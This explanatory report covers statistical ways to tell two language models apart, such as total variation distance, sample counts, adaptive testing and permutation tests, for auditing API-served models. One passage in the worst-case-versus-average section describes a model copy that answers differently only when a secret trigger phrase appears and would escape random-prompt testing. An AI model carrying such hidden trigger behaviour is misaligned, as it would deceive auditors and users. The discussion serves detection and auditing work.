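# Measuring how far apart two AI models are by the inputs that best tell them apart

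## What it means to tell two models apart

A language model is a program that takes in text, called a prompt, and produces text in reply. One way to measure how much two models differ is by how accurately an observer who chooses the prompts could tell which model is answering. The models behave alike if no prompt lets the observer do better than guessing, and they are as far apart as possible if some prompt lets the observer identify the model every time.

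The question matters in practice because most people don't have a copy of the model they use. They send a prompt to a provider's server through an API (a programming interface reached over the internet) and get text back. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes who relies on the model staying the same: developers whose applications might break, researchers who want to repeat an experiment, and regulators who assess a model once and assume that the API will keep serving it. These users have no practical way to verify that the model hasn't changed.

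### An answer is a draw from a distribution

Comparing two answers is not enough, because a language model has no single answer to a prompt. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The conversion depends on a setting called temperature, T. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

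P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

If only two tokens have any real chance of coming next after a prompt, and their scores are 2 and 1, the leading token has a probability of 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. The software adds each chosen token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one, until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A model's response distribution is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible answers to one prompt under fixed settings.

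Suppose a model asked to name a color answers "blue" with probability 0.6 and "green" with probability 0.4. Two requests to this model return different colors 48% of the time. If a second model answers blue and green equally often, its answer differs from the first model's 50% of the time. The two models differ in how often they give each color, and it takes many requests to see that.

Providers can alter a model's response distribution in several ways. Fine-tuning trains the model on more examples, which changes its weights, the numbers (often billions) it learned in training. Quantization stores those weights with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and shifts its scores a little. A system prompt is text placed before the user's message, often instructions about role or tone, that changes the answers without changing the weights.

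Users of some recent models can no longer set the temperature, so an observer has to accept the randomness the provider sets. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that GPT-5-series reasoning models do not let the user set the temperature. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) cites Google documentation that lists the setting as deprecated and ignored from Gemini 3.6 Flash onward. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 also silently ignores the setting.

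### Why identical weights can give different answers

In practice, setting the temperature to zero often does not remove the randomness from a model's output. Computers round the result of every floating-point addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software chooses the order of addition to suit the batch's size, which depends on how busy the server is. The same prompt can therefore get token scores that differ in their last digits from one minute to the next. When two tokens are nearly tied for first place, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then continues from a different token.

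The best-known demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the company used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. These routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed-order versions.

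Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often individual swaps occur. They ran the same token sequences through a small Qwen model twice alone and then in a batch of 32. The two solo runs matched at every step. Batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, about 0.19%, and at each of those steps the top two scores were within 0.05 of each other.

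Rare swaps add up over a long answer. In a second experiment, with a version fine-tuned on school mathematics problems and run in a coarser number format, 53.8% of 256 answers differed somewhere between the solo run and the batch. The per-token swap rate gives about the same figure. There were 197 swaps in roughly 30,000 tokens, or 0.65% per token, and an answer averaged 119 tokens, so the chance of at least one swap is 1 − (1 − 0.0065)¹¹⁹, or about 54%. These are small models, and the rates depend heavily on circumstances. For one model, sequences of exactly 512 tokens showed no batch effect at any batch size tried, while sequences of 384 tokens did, so a test of only the longer ones would have missed the effect.

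*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives other reasons, besides batching, why one model can answer the same input differently. One is differences between chips and software versions. Another is mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only some parts of the network and the choice of parts can depend on other users' requests. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the software's random draws, does not prevent these differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls the draw, not the arithmetic that precedes it. A mismatch between two answers, even at temperature zero, is therefore weak evidence on its own that they came from different models.

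### Weights, served system and behavior

"The same model" can mean three things. It can mean the same weights, which one could check by comparing the files digit by digit. It can mean the same served system, which includes the weights, the system prompt, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and any filters that block or rewrite answers. Or it can mean the same behavior, which is the same response distribution for every prompt.

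One of the three can easily change while another stays the same. A new system prompt changes the served system, and usually the behavior, but not the weights. Reordering the neurons inside a network along with their connections produces a different file that computes the same function, apart from rounding. Users often cannot see what a served system includes besides the weights. For *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) asked models for today's date through OpenRouter with no system prompt. The question took 12 input tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7. Differences in how models cut text into tokens are too small to explain a hundredfold gap, and from the second call on, 1,152 of Grok's tokens came from a cache, which points to a fixed block of added text. Parikh could not see the text or tell whether Grok's developer or OpenRouter had added it.

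Two models' answers can show that their response distributions differ, but not whether new weights, a new prompt or a new kind of chip caused the difference. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their colleagues accept this limit and don't try to separate the causes because, they argue, any systematic difference can spoil an experiment or an application. A regulator who wants to know whether a company has retrained its model needs evidence beyond a difference in answers.

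### What the observer can see

How much more the observer can see depends on access. With black-box access, the observer sees only the output text. Grey-box access, as this report uses the term, adds token probabilities, which APIs usually report as logarithms ("logprobs"). White-box access adds the weights and everything computed from them. Each level includes the one before, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains, and outsiders testing the most advanced systems often get only black-box access.

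Papers define grey-box access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, extend it to some of a model's internal activity. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term for access to server logs, system prompts and records of what an AI agent did, but not to the weights.

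Token probabilities greatly reduce the number of requests an observer needs. A black-box observer who wants to know how often a model answers "blue" has to ask repeatedly, and after 100 requests the estimate still has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A grey-box observer can get the figure from one request, subject to the numerical variation described above. Chauvin, Le Merrer and their colleagues observed this variation when they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and the logprobs fluctuated around their averages. But few services offer this kind of access. The same group found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter (each an address at which one provider serves a named model) returned logprobs, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Providers have a reason to withhold logprobs, because outsiders can use them to work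 out details of a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note.

### False positives and power

Because models' answers vary by chance, a test can find a difference between two models that doesn't exist, or miss one that does. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 60% of the time. A tester flips it 100 times and calls it weighted if it lands heads at least 59 times. The tester will call a fair coin weighted 4.4% of the time, and each of these verdicts is a false positive. The tester will correctly call a weighted coin weighted about 62% of the time and miss it the other 38%. The 62% is the test's power, the probability that it detects a difference that exists.

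With only 10 flips, the tester has to require at least 9 heads to keep false positives under 5%, and the power is then also just under 5%. A tester who reports "no sign of weighting" has therefore learned almost nothing about the coin. With 1,000 flips and a threshold of 527 heads, the test almost always detects the weighted coin. The same numbers apply if the coin is replaced with a prompt that has two likely answers. At a 5% false-positive rate, a monitor that ran one such test every hour on an unchanged model would raise about 440 false alarms a year.

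What counts as a false alarm depends on what the tester means by "the same". *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether two sets of answers come from exactly the same distribution. Karvonen and colleagues test whether a provider followed an agreed specification, and they allow for the numerical noise found among setups they regard as honest. If a provider moved the same weights to a different chip, the first test, with enough data, would correctly report a difference that would be a false alarm in the second.

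### Four jobs that benchmark scores do not settle

People want to tell models apart for four main reasons. The first is to check whether the model behind a name has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts how infrastructure faults in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. The second is to identify an unknown model. Parikh, for example, found an endpoint serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The third is to describe which prompts two models handle differently, and how. The fourth is to confirm that the results of a safety test apply to the model the public is using.

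A shortcut for all four is to compare the models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Unequal scores can be a useful warning that the models differ, but equal scores are little evidence that they behave alike. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models each answer a share α of the questions correctly, the share they both answer correctly can be anywhere from max(0, 2α − 1) to α. At 75% accuracy the lower limit is 50%, in which case only the first model is right on a quarter of the questions and only the second is right on another quarter. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) points out that two models with 50% accuracy on yes-or-no questions could disagree on every one.

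Real models do not reach that extreme, but they disagree a lot. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions, and among those scoring above 60%, the range was still 16% to 38%. Yang and Wang rule out random noise because decoding was deterministic. That is probably a little too strong, since batching can change a model's output even at temperature zero, but numerical noise seems unlikely to explain most of a gap this size. These disagreements can also change a study's results. When eight models graded the essays from a trial of a reading program, the program's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 with human graders.

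A model and its quantized copy are much more alike, but they can also have similar overall accuracy while differing in which questions they get right, though on fewer questions. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

Scores taken with greedy decoding leave out even more because they record only the top answer, a weakness that *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) stresses. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 gets the same score as one that gives it 0.51, although at temperature 1 the second would be wrong almost half the time. Benchmark authors also choose questions to measure ability. A question that both models always answer correctly raises both scores but doesn't help an observer work out which model is answering.

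## Defining the distance as the best achievable accuracy

A score on a fixed set of questions doesn't measure how well an observer could tell two models apart with better questions. A guessing game does. A secret flip of a fair coin decides whether the observer is connected to model M or model N. The observer sends one prompt, reads one answer and guesses which model wrote it. The observer knows both models' response distributions exactly, so a guess can be wrong only when both models could have given that answer. Cryptographers define security with games of this kind, and *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) uses one to judge how closely a small model imitates the larger model whose answers it learned from.

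### One prompt and one answer

Write M(y|x) for the probability that M gives answer y to prompt x, and N(y|x) for the same probability under N. After reading y, the observer does best by naming whichever model gives y the higher probability. Over all possible answers, this rule is right with probability

accuracy = ½ Σ_y max(M(y|x), N(y|x)).

The larger of two numbers equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, and each model's probabilities add up to 1. The formula therefore simplifies to

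accuracy = ½ (1 + TV), where TV = ½ Σ_y |M(y|x) − N(y|x)|.

TV is the total variation distance, which ranges from 0 when the two distributions are the same to 1 when they have no answer in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one event, such as "the answer is a refusal" or "the answer starts with a vowel". This difference is largest for the set of all answers that M gives more often than N does.

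In the color-naming example, M outputs "blue" 60% of the time and "green" 40%, while N outputs each half the time, so TV is 0.1. The observer guesses M after "blue" and N after "green". The guess is right 60% of the time when M is answering and 50% of the time when N is, or 55% overall. The distinguishing advantage, which is accuracy minus one half, is 0.05.

The fair coin is a convention, and it affects the result. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014) gives the formula for a biased coin, which weights each model's probabilities by the chance that the coin picks that model. If the observer starts out 90% sure that M is answering, neither color is strong enough evidence to overturn that belief. The best strategy is then to guess M whatever the answer, which is right 90% of the time. Someone monitoring a service that rarely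 changes starts out in a similar position.

TV also limits any statistical test. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, recall that the false-positive rate and the rate of missed differences add up to at least 1 − TV, so a test's power can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If a prompt has a TV of 0.03, a test that uses one answer and allows 5% false positives has a power of at most 8%.

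### The distance between two models

The observer is free to choose the prompt, so the distance between the models should reflect the best choice. The worst-case distance is

d(M, N) = sup_x TV(M(·|x), N(·|x)),

where "sup", the supremum, means the largest value over all prompts x in a stated class, or the value they approach if none is largest. The best accuracy in the game is then (1 + d)/2: 50% if d is 0, 60% if d is 0.2 and 100% if d is 1. Picking the prompt at random would not help, because the accuracy would then be an average over prompts, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

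This quantity is a distance in the mathematical sense. It is symmetric, since swapping M and N leaves every gap |M(y|x) − N(y|x)| the same size. It is zero only if the two models have the same response distribution on every prompt in the class. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026) use the same standard for black-box access in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, where two models are different if and only if their response distributions differ on at least one query. Two models with different weights can therefore have a distance of zero.

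The distance also obeys the triangle inequality: for any third model P, d(M, P) ≤ d(M, N) + d(N, P). TV obeys this inequality on each prompt because |a − c| ≤ |a − b| + |b − c|. So on any prompt, the TV between M and P is at most the TV between M and N plus the TV between N and P, and these two are at most d(M, N) and d(N, P).

The triangle inequality limits how fast small changes can add up. Suppose a provider updates a model ten times, and each version is at a distance of 0.02 from the one before. A tester who sees one answer can tell neighboring versions apart with at most 51% accuracy. The last version can be at most 0.2 from the first. It reaches that distance if, for example, the refusal rate on one prompt rises by two percentage points with every update, from 10% to 30%. The tester can then tell the first version from the last with 60% accuracy. The total distance can also be much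 smaller, since a later update may undo an earlier one or affect different prompts. Comparing each version only with its predecessor could miss a drift that a comparison with the original would reveal.

### How many answers it takes

An observer who can ask more than once will do better. Suppose the observer sends the same prompt n times, each in a new conversation, and the answers are independent. The accuracy formula still holds if TV is measured between the two models' distributions over lists of n answers. But this TV can't be calculated from the TV for one answer alone.

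A related quantity behaves more simply. The Bhattacharyya coefficient of two distributions is

ρ = Σ_y √(M(y|x) N(y|x)).

It equals 1 if the distributions are the same and 0 if they have no answer in common. For n independent answers, the coefficient is just ρⁿ. Jolad, Roman and colleagues (2012), in *A New Family of Bounded Divergence Measures and Application to Signal Detection*, give bounds that Kailath derived in 1967. For n answers they become

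½ (1 − √(1 − ρ²ⁿ)) ≤ lowest possible error ≤ ½ ρⁿ.

Reaching 95% accuracy means reducing the error to 5%. The right-hand bound guarantees this once ρⁿ falls to 0.1, and the left-hand bound rules it out while ρ²ⁿ is above 0.19. The number of answers needed is therefore between 0.83/(−ln ρ) and 2.30/(−ln ρ).

Suppose M refuses a prompt 2% of the time, N refuses it 5% of the time, and the observer records only whether the model refused. TV is 0.03, so one response gives an accuracy of 51.5%. The coefficient ρ is √(0.02 × 0.05) + √(0.98 × 0.95), or about 0.9965, so the observer needs between about 240 and 660 responses for 95% accuracy. For a prompt that M refuses 50% of the time and N refuses 10% of the time, TV is 0.4, ρ is about 0.894, and the observer needs between about 8 and 21 responses. Adding up the binomial probabilities gives the exact requirement, about 380 responses for the first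 prompt and 12 for the second.

The table adds two more prompts with a TV of 0.03.

| Rates under the two models | TV | Accuracy from one answer | Bounds on answers needed for 95% | Exact number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 3% | 0.03 | 51.5% | 55 to 152 | 76 |
| 2% and 5% | 0.03 | 51.5% | 238 to 658 | about 380 |
| 50% and 53% | 0.03 | 51.5% | 1,843 to 5,110 | about 3,000 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.4 | 70% | 8 to 21 | 12 |

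Three of these prompts are equally useful for a single guess, but one of them takes about 40 times as many answers as another to tell the models apart. If one model never refuses, a single refusal shows that the answer came from the other model. If both refuse about half the time, each refusal is weak evidence, so the observer has to count many of them.

The best prompt therefore depends on how many answers the observer gets. A prompt with rates of 50% and 55% has a TV of 0.05, so it is better than the prompt with rates of 0% and 3% when the observer gets only one answer. But it needs about 1,080 answers to reach 95% accuracy, while the 0% and 3% prompt needs 76.

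In general, the number of answers needed is proportional to 1/h², up to a constant factor. Here h² is the Hellinger divergence used by Vallinayagam and colleagues, h² = Σ_y (√M(y|x) − √N(y|x))², which equals 2(1 − ρ). It always lies between TV² and 2TV, so when differences are small, making TV ten times smaller can multiply the number of answers by roughly 10 to 100. A stricter accuracy target has a much smaller effect. Lowering the tolerated error from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the upper bound on the number of answers by 2.7.

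One kind of mistake is often worse than the other. Someone who runs a test every hour may accept a fairly high chance of missing a small change in order to avoid false alarms. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) derives a formula, again correct up to a constant factor, for observers who set different limits on the two error rates.

### Choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers

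So far the observer has sent the same prompt repeatedly. An observer who reads each answer before choosing the next prompt might need fewer requests. Information theorists have studied whether this is true for channels, which return a random output for each input, as a language model with fixed settings does.

In the long run, adaptive questioning gives no advantage if the observer already knows both channels. As the number of requests n grows, the lowest possible error shrinks roughly like e^(−Cn) for some constant C. Hayashi (2008), in *Discrimination of two channels by adaptive methods*, proved that choosing inputs adaptively cannot increase C, and that repeating the single best input achieves it. The constant is

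C = max_x max_{0≤s≤1} [−ln Σ_y M(y|x)^(1−s) N(y|x)^s].

At s = ½, the bracket equals −ln ρ, which appears in the bounds above. Hayashi proved the same for an observer who minimizes one error rate while keeping the other below a fixed limit or making it shrink at a required speed. The best strategy sometimes needs a random mix of two inputs, but only when the required speed is so high that the minimized error rate approaches 1, and even then it doesn't need to be adaptive.

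The theorem requires each output to depend only on the current input, which is true if every request starts a new conversation and the service keeps no memory of the user. The two distributions must also not be too far apart, in a technical sense. Most importantly, the observer must know both channels in advance. A user who has only one of the two models, or neither, doesn't know which prompt is best, and the theorem gives no method for finding it.

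With only a few requests, adaptive questioning can help even when the observer knows both channels. Harrow, Hassidim and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive versus non-adaptive strategies for quantum channel discrimination*, built a pair of ordinary channels for which the best single input gives 86.8% accuracy, the best pair of inputs fixed in advance gives 93.4%, and the best adaptive pair gives 95.4%. The adaptive observer starts with an input that is slightly worse on its own. Its output points to the right channel 76% of the time and the wrong one 4% of the time. The remaining 20% of the time it is no help, and the observer then uses the best single input. If the output points to the first channel, the observer next tries an input to which that channel always gives the same output. The other channel gives that output only half the time, so a different output shows that the first result pointed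 to the wrong channel.

The gain here is two percentage points. Wilde, Berta and colleagues (2018), in *Amortized Channel Divergence for Asymptotic Quantum Channel Discrimination*, describe the same split for ordinary channels, where adaptive strategies have an advantage at finite numbers of uses but not in the long-run rate.

No strategy gives complete certainty unless a single prompt can. Harrow and colleagues prove this by considering the last prompt. If the first n − 1 answers don't always identify the model, some record of those prompts and answers is possible under both models. For the strategy never to fail, the last prompt must then separate the models perfectly, so the observer could have sent that prompt alone. When no prompt has a TV of exactly 1, more answers bring the error closer to zero, but it never reaches zero.

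### Why the unrestricted distance is nearly always close to 1

If the observer may send any prompt, almost any two versions of a model are at a distance close to 1, because asking for the model's name is often enough to tell them apart. If one version always gives its version number as 4.1 and the next always gives 4.2, TV on that prompt is 1, even if the versions agree on everything else.

Some models answer such questions vaguely. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash typically replied that Google had trained it, without naming a model, and sometimes added that it had no versions. But the observer can try many other prompts. Parikh found that a model's unusual one-word answers tend to recur, so a model that says "petrichor" where most others say "lavender" is likely to say it again. A few such habits can be enough to tell two models apart almost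 perfectly, even if none of them matters to a user.

Long answers also increase the distance, because small differences accumulate from token to token. Suppose two models' next-token distributions differ so slightly that their Bhattacharyya coefficient is 0.999 at every step. Over an answer of 5,000 tokens, the coefficient falls to 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.007. An observer who can read both models' token probabilities could then tell which model wrote a single answer more than 99.6% of the time, so a prompt that asks for a long story can bring the distance close to 1.

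Under greedy decoding with exactly repeatable arithmetic, each model has a single answer to each prompt. TV on a prompt is therefore either 0 or 1, and the worst-case distance is 1 if the models disagree on any prompt. Two copies of the same weights on different chips would be at distance 1 if rounding changed the choice between two nearly tied tokens just once in one long answer.

A distance of 1 could therefore mean either a trivial change or a complete replacement. To get a useful number, we have to limit what the observer may do.

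### Limiting the observer

Under Hasan's definition, a model S is (ε, q, t, A)-indistinguishable from a model T if no observer in the class A, sending at most q prompts and staying within a computing budget t, achieves a distinguishing advantage greater than ε. With ε = 0.05, for instance, no such observer can guess right more than 55% of the time. The claim also specifies a distribution of prompts. If the observer can freely choose one prompt and faces no other limit, the smallest ε that satisfies the definition is half the worst-case distance.

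**Prompts.** Restricting the prompts to, say, medical questions prevents the observer from asking for the model's name and makes the distance easier to interpret. But the distance then measures differences only on those prompts, so a version that gives the same medical advice and much worse legal advice would be at distance zero. Deciding what to exclude is also difficult, because an observer who can't ask for the model's name may still be able to ask about recent events and infer which version was trained later.

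Hasan describes the observer's prompts as "drawn from, or selected with respect to" the stated distribution, without specifying which. Rare prompts hardly count if the prompts are drawn at random, but a single rare prompt can decide the result if the observer may select any prompt that could occur. Anyone who states a value of ε should state which of the two applies.

One can also limit what the observer sees of each answer. Hasan describes observers that see only the response, observers that also see the prompt, and observers that see only a label such as "refused" or "complied". Reducing an answer to a label can never increase TV, because any event defined with the labels can also be defined with the full texts. If M always refuses with "I can't help with that" and N always refuses with "Sorry, I can't assist", TV is 1 for the texts and 0 for the labels. That suits someone who cares only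 about refusals, but the labels also hide differences that could matter. Hasan gives the example of a medical assistant that may keep its main advice and drop its warnings, and a refusal label would be the same in both cases.

An observer can detect any fixed difference with enough answers, so a result is incomplete without a query budget. After q requests, even adaptive ones, the total variation (TV) distance between the two models' distributions over transcripts is at most q times the worst-case distance for a single request. If that worst-case distance is 0.0001, a hundred requests yield an accuracy of at most 50.5%. This guarantee does not cover an observer who exceeds the budget or several observers who share their answers. With ten answers to the prompt that M refuses 2% of the time and N refuses 5%, one user can identify the model with 61% accuracy. Forty such users who pooled their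 answers would exceed 95%.

Some differences between models exist in theory but can't be detected in practice. Suppose one service returns 1,000 truly random digits and another expands a secret 128-bit number into 1,000 digits. The second service can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so an observer who could try every secret number would almost always identify it. If the generator is secure, no practical observer could. Limiting the observer's computation excludes such differences, but the resulting distance can then miss what someone with a shortcut, such as knowledge of the secret number, could detect.

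Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, limit both the observer's computation and how much text it sees at once. They prove that training a recurrent neural network to predict the next token can produce a model whose output is hard to distinguish from the training text. No observer below a chosen size that examines k tokens at a time can tell the two apart by more than a chosen margin. The observers are also recurrent networks. A small observer can still be effective, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, checking whether given values make a logical formula true takes far less computation than finding such values.

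Cao and Vempala measure advantage on a different scale from Hasan. They use the difference between the probabilities that an observer accepts text from each source, which can be as large as TV for one fixed prompt. Hasan uses accuracy minus one half, which can be at most TV/2. Doubling Hasan's figure puts the two on the same scale.

An experiment can show that S fails the definition for a given ε but cannot prove that S meets it. The definition covers every observer in the class, while Hasan's experiments, like any others, include only a few, and the reported result is that of the most successful. The measured advantage is therefore an estimated lower bound on what the best observer in the class could achieve.

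### Other ways to compare two response distributions

TV is hard to calculate for long answers because the number of possible texts is enormous. It also treats "Yes." and "Yes!" as completely different answers. Researchers often use other measures instead, though these are less directly linked to accuracy.

The most common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(M‖N) = Σ_y M(y|x) ln(M(y|x)/N(y|x)).

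KL divergence is convenient mainly because it adds up, so its value for n independent answers is n times its value for one. If the tester fixes the false-positive rate and treats M as the reference, the chance of failing to notice N eventually shrinks like e^(−n·KL), by Stein's lemma. For the refusal rates of 2% and 5%, KL is about 0.012, so the chance of a miss halves about every 57 answers once n is large.

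But KL isn't a distance, because swapping the models changes its value. It also has no upper limit. Suppose M gives one answer once in a thousand requests and a second answer the rest of the time, while N always gives the second answer. Then KL(M‖N) is infinite, KL(N‖M) is about 0.001, and TV is 0.001. So KL can be infinite even when two models are nearly impossible to tell apart from one answer.

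A small KL does guarantee a small TV, because TV ≤ √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. In the refusal example, this gives an upper limit of 0.078, while the true TV is 0.03. Cao and Vempala use a version for documents of n tokens, where KL compares the two sources' distributions over whole documents. An observer who examines k tokens at a time has an average advantage of at most √(k·KL/(2n)). With 1,000-token documents, a KL of 2 and windows of 10 tokens, the limit is 0.1.

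Other measures take the meaning of the answers into account. They start from an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes for each text so that similar texts get similar lists. If X and X′ are two answers from M, and Y and Y′ two answers from N, the energy distance is

2 × average ‖X − Y‖ − average ‖X − X′‖ − average ‖Y − Y′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists. The last two terms subtract the variation that each model shows on its own. In the color example, count two answers as distance 1 apart if they differ and 0 if they match. M's answer differs from N's 50% of the time, two of M's answers differ 48% of the time, and two of N's differ 50% of the time. The energy distance is 1.00 − 0.48 − 0.50 = 0.02.

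Without that subtraction, random variation can look like a difference between models. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) compared 32 models by embedding each one's answers to the same 10,000 prompts and averaging the straight-line distance between paired answers. If the answers are sampled randomly, two separate sets from the same model would also be some distance apart. The measure is therefore better suited to ranking pairs of models than to deciding whether two models are the same.

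Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works with a similarity score k, called a kernel, in place of distance. Its square is

average k(X, X′) + average k(Y, Y′) − 2 × average k(X, Y).

If matching colors score 1 and different colors score 0, this is 0.52 + 0.50 − 1.00, again 0.02. Qiao and colleagues used an MMD over the tokens within each answer as a cross-check. It ranked the pairs of models in almost the same order as their simpler average did (rank correlation 0.98).

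The energy distance and MMD can be estimated from samples of answers without token probabilities, which is why kernel tests are popular for black-box comparisons. For a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions of the embedded answers are the same. Neither measure translates directly into accuracy, but if the similarity score of a text with itself is 1, TV is at least MMD/2, so models with a large MMD are easy to tell apart. Models may also be easy to tell apart when MMD is small, because the embedding may place two very different answers, such as a correct dose and a wrong one, close together.

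### Worst case against average

Any measure computed on single prompts needs a rule for combining the results across prompts. Qiao and colleagues take the mean. Helm and colleagues average a squared per-prompt distance, such as the energy distance, over a set of prompts and take the square root. The worst-case distance is the largest per-prompt value.

In the average-TV version of the guessing game, the prompt is drawn at random from a distribution P and the observer sees both the prompt and the answer. The best achievable accuracy is then (1 + average TV)/2. This fits someone who watches ordinary users question the model, while the worst case fits someone who is looking for a difference. The average is never larger than the worst case over the same prompts, but it can be far smaller.

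Let N be a copy of M that gives the same answers unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, in which case N gives an answer that M never gives. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the phrase. The average distance is then 0.000001, and the worst-case distance is 1. An observer who knows the phrase can identify the model with certainty from a single request. An observer who draws prompts at random needs about 2.3 million requests to reach 95% accuracy, because both models answer prompts without the phrase in the same way.

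Another pair of models could have a TV of 0.000001 on every prompt. Their average distance would be the same as in the example, but no prompt would let an observer who sees one answer do noticeably better than guessing. The average also depends on P. If P never produces a prompt with the secret phrase, the average distance between M and N is exactly zero.

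## Testing for a difference on a fixed set of prompts

The formulas for accuracy and TV require both models' exact response distributions. A tester who can only sample responses has to estimate the distance, then check whether chance alone could have produced an estimate that large.

### From answers to a verdict

The tester fixes the prompts and the settings, such as the temperature, system prompt and maximum answer length, and uses them for both the reference and the endpoint. The tester collects answers from both, each in a new conversation, and computes a test statistic, a single number that tends to be larger when the models differ. The tester then computes the statistic many times comparing the reference with itself, to see how large it gets when there is no difference. The p-value is the share of these self-comparisons that give a statistic at least as large as the one observed between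 the reference and the endpoint. If the p-value is below a limit set in advance, usually 5%, the tester concludes that the response distributions differ on these prompts.

Suppose the prompt asks for heads or tails. In 50 requests to each side, the reference answers heads 30 times and tails 20 times, while the endpoint answers heads 42 times and tails 8 times. The estimated TV is |0.60 − 0.84| = 0.24. The two sides together gave 72 heads and 28 tails, so without any difference each side should give about 36 and 14. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared gaps from these counts, each divided by the count itself:

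6²/36 + 6²/14 + 6²/36 + 6²/14 = 7.14.

The standard chi-square curve turns this into a p-value of about 0.008.

A permutation test gets a p-value without relying on a curve. The tester pools the 100 answers and randomly splits them into two groups of 50. If the two models are the same, every split is equally likely. A gap of 12 heads or more, in either direction, occurs in 1.3% of splits. This p-value is exact, while the chi-square p-value is an approximation and a little too small here. Both are below 5%, but at a 1% limit only the chi-square test would find a difference. With several prompts, the tester can shuffle each prompt's answers separately. *AgentProv* (2026) does this in a test of which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as Gmail and Outlook.

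A tester can get a small p-value and still have only a rough estimate of the distance. In this example, the 95% confidence interval for the true TV runs from about 0.07 to 0.41.

### Why identical models appear to differ

If two models both answer heads half the time, a tester who takes 50 answers from each will get an estimated TV of about 0.08 on average. The true value is zero, but TV can't be negative, so chance differences in either direction raise the estimate instead of canceling out. The bias grows with the number of possible answers. With ten equally likely answers, the average estimate is about 0.24, the same as in the example above, where the models probably did differ. If the answers are long texts that never repeat word for word, the estimate is 1 even for a model compared with itself.

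Collecting more answers reduces the bias slowly. Reducing it from 0.08 to 0.008 takes 5,000 answers from each side instead of 50. The p-value already allows for the bias because it comes from comparisons that have the same bias, but the estimated distance still includes it.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTDNA*, worked out the size of this bias for the squared MMD. If a tester takes R answers per prompt from each model and computes the distance in the simplest way, then on average

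estimated squared distance = true squared distance + V_M/R + V_N/R.

V measures how much a model's answers vary. When the similarity of a text with itself is 1, V is 1 minus the average similarity of two independent answers. For a model that says heads half the time, with a similarity of 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, V is 0.5. Two such models would appear to have a squared distance of 0.25 with four answers each and 0.02 with 50. In the example with 30 and 42 heads, the uncorrected squared distance is 0.115, and subtracting estimates of the two noise terms leaves 0.100.

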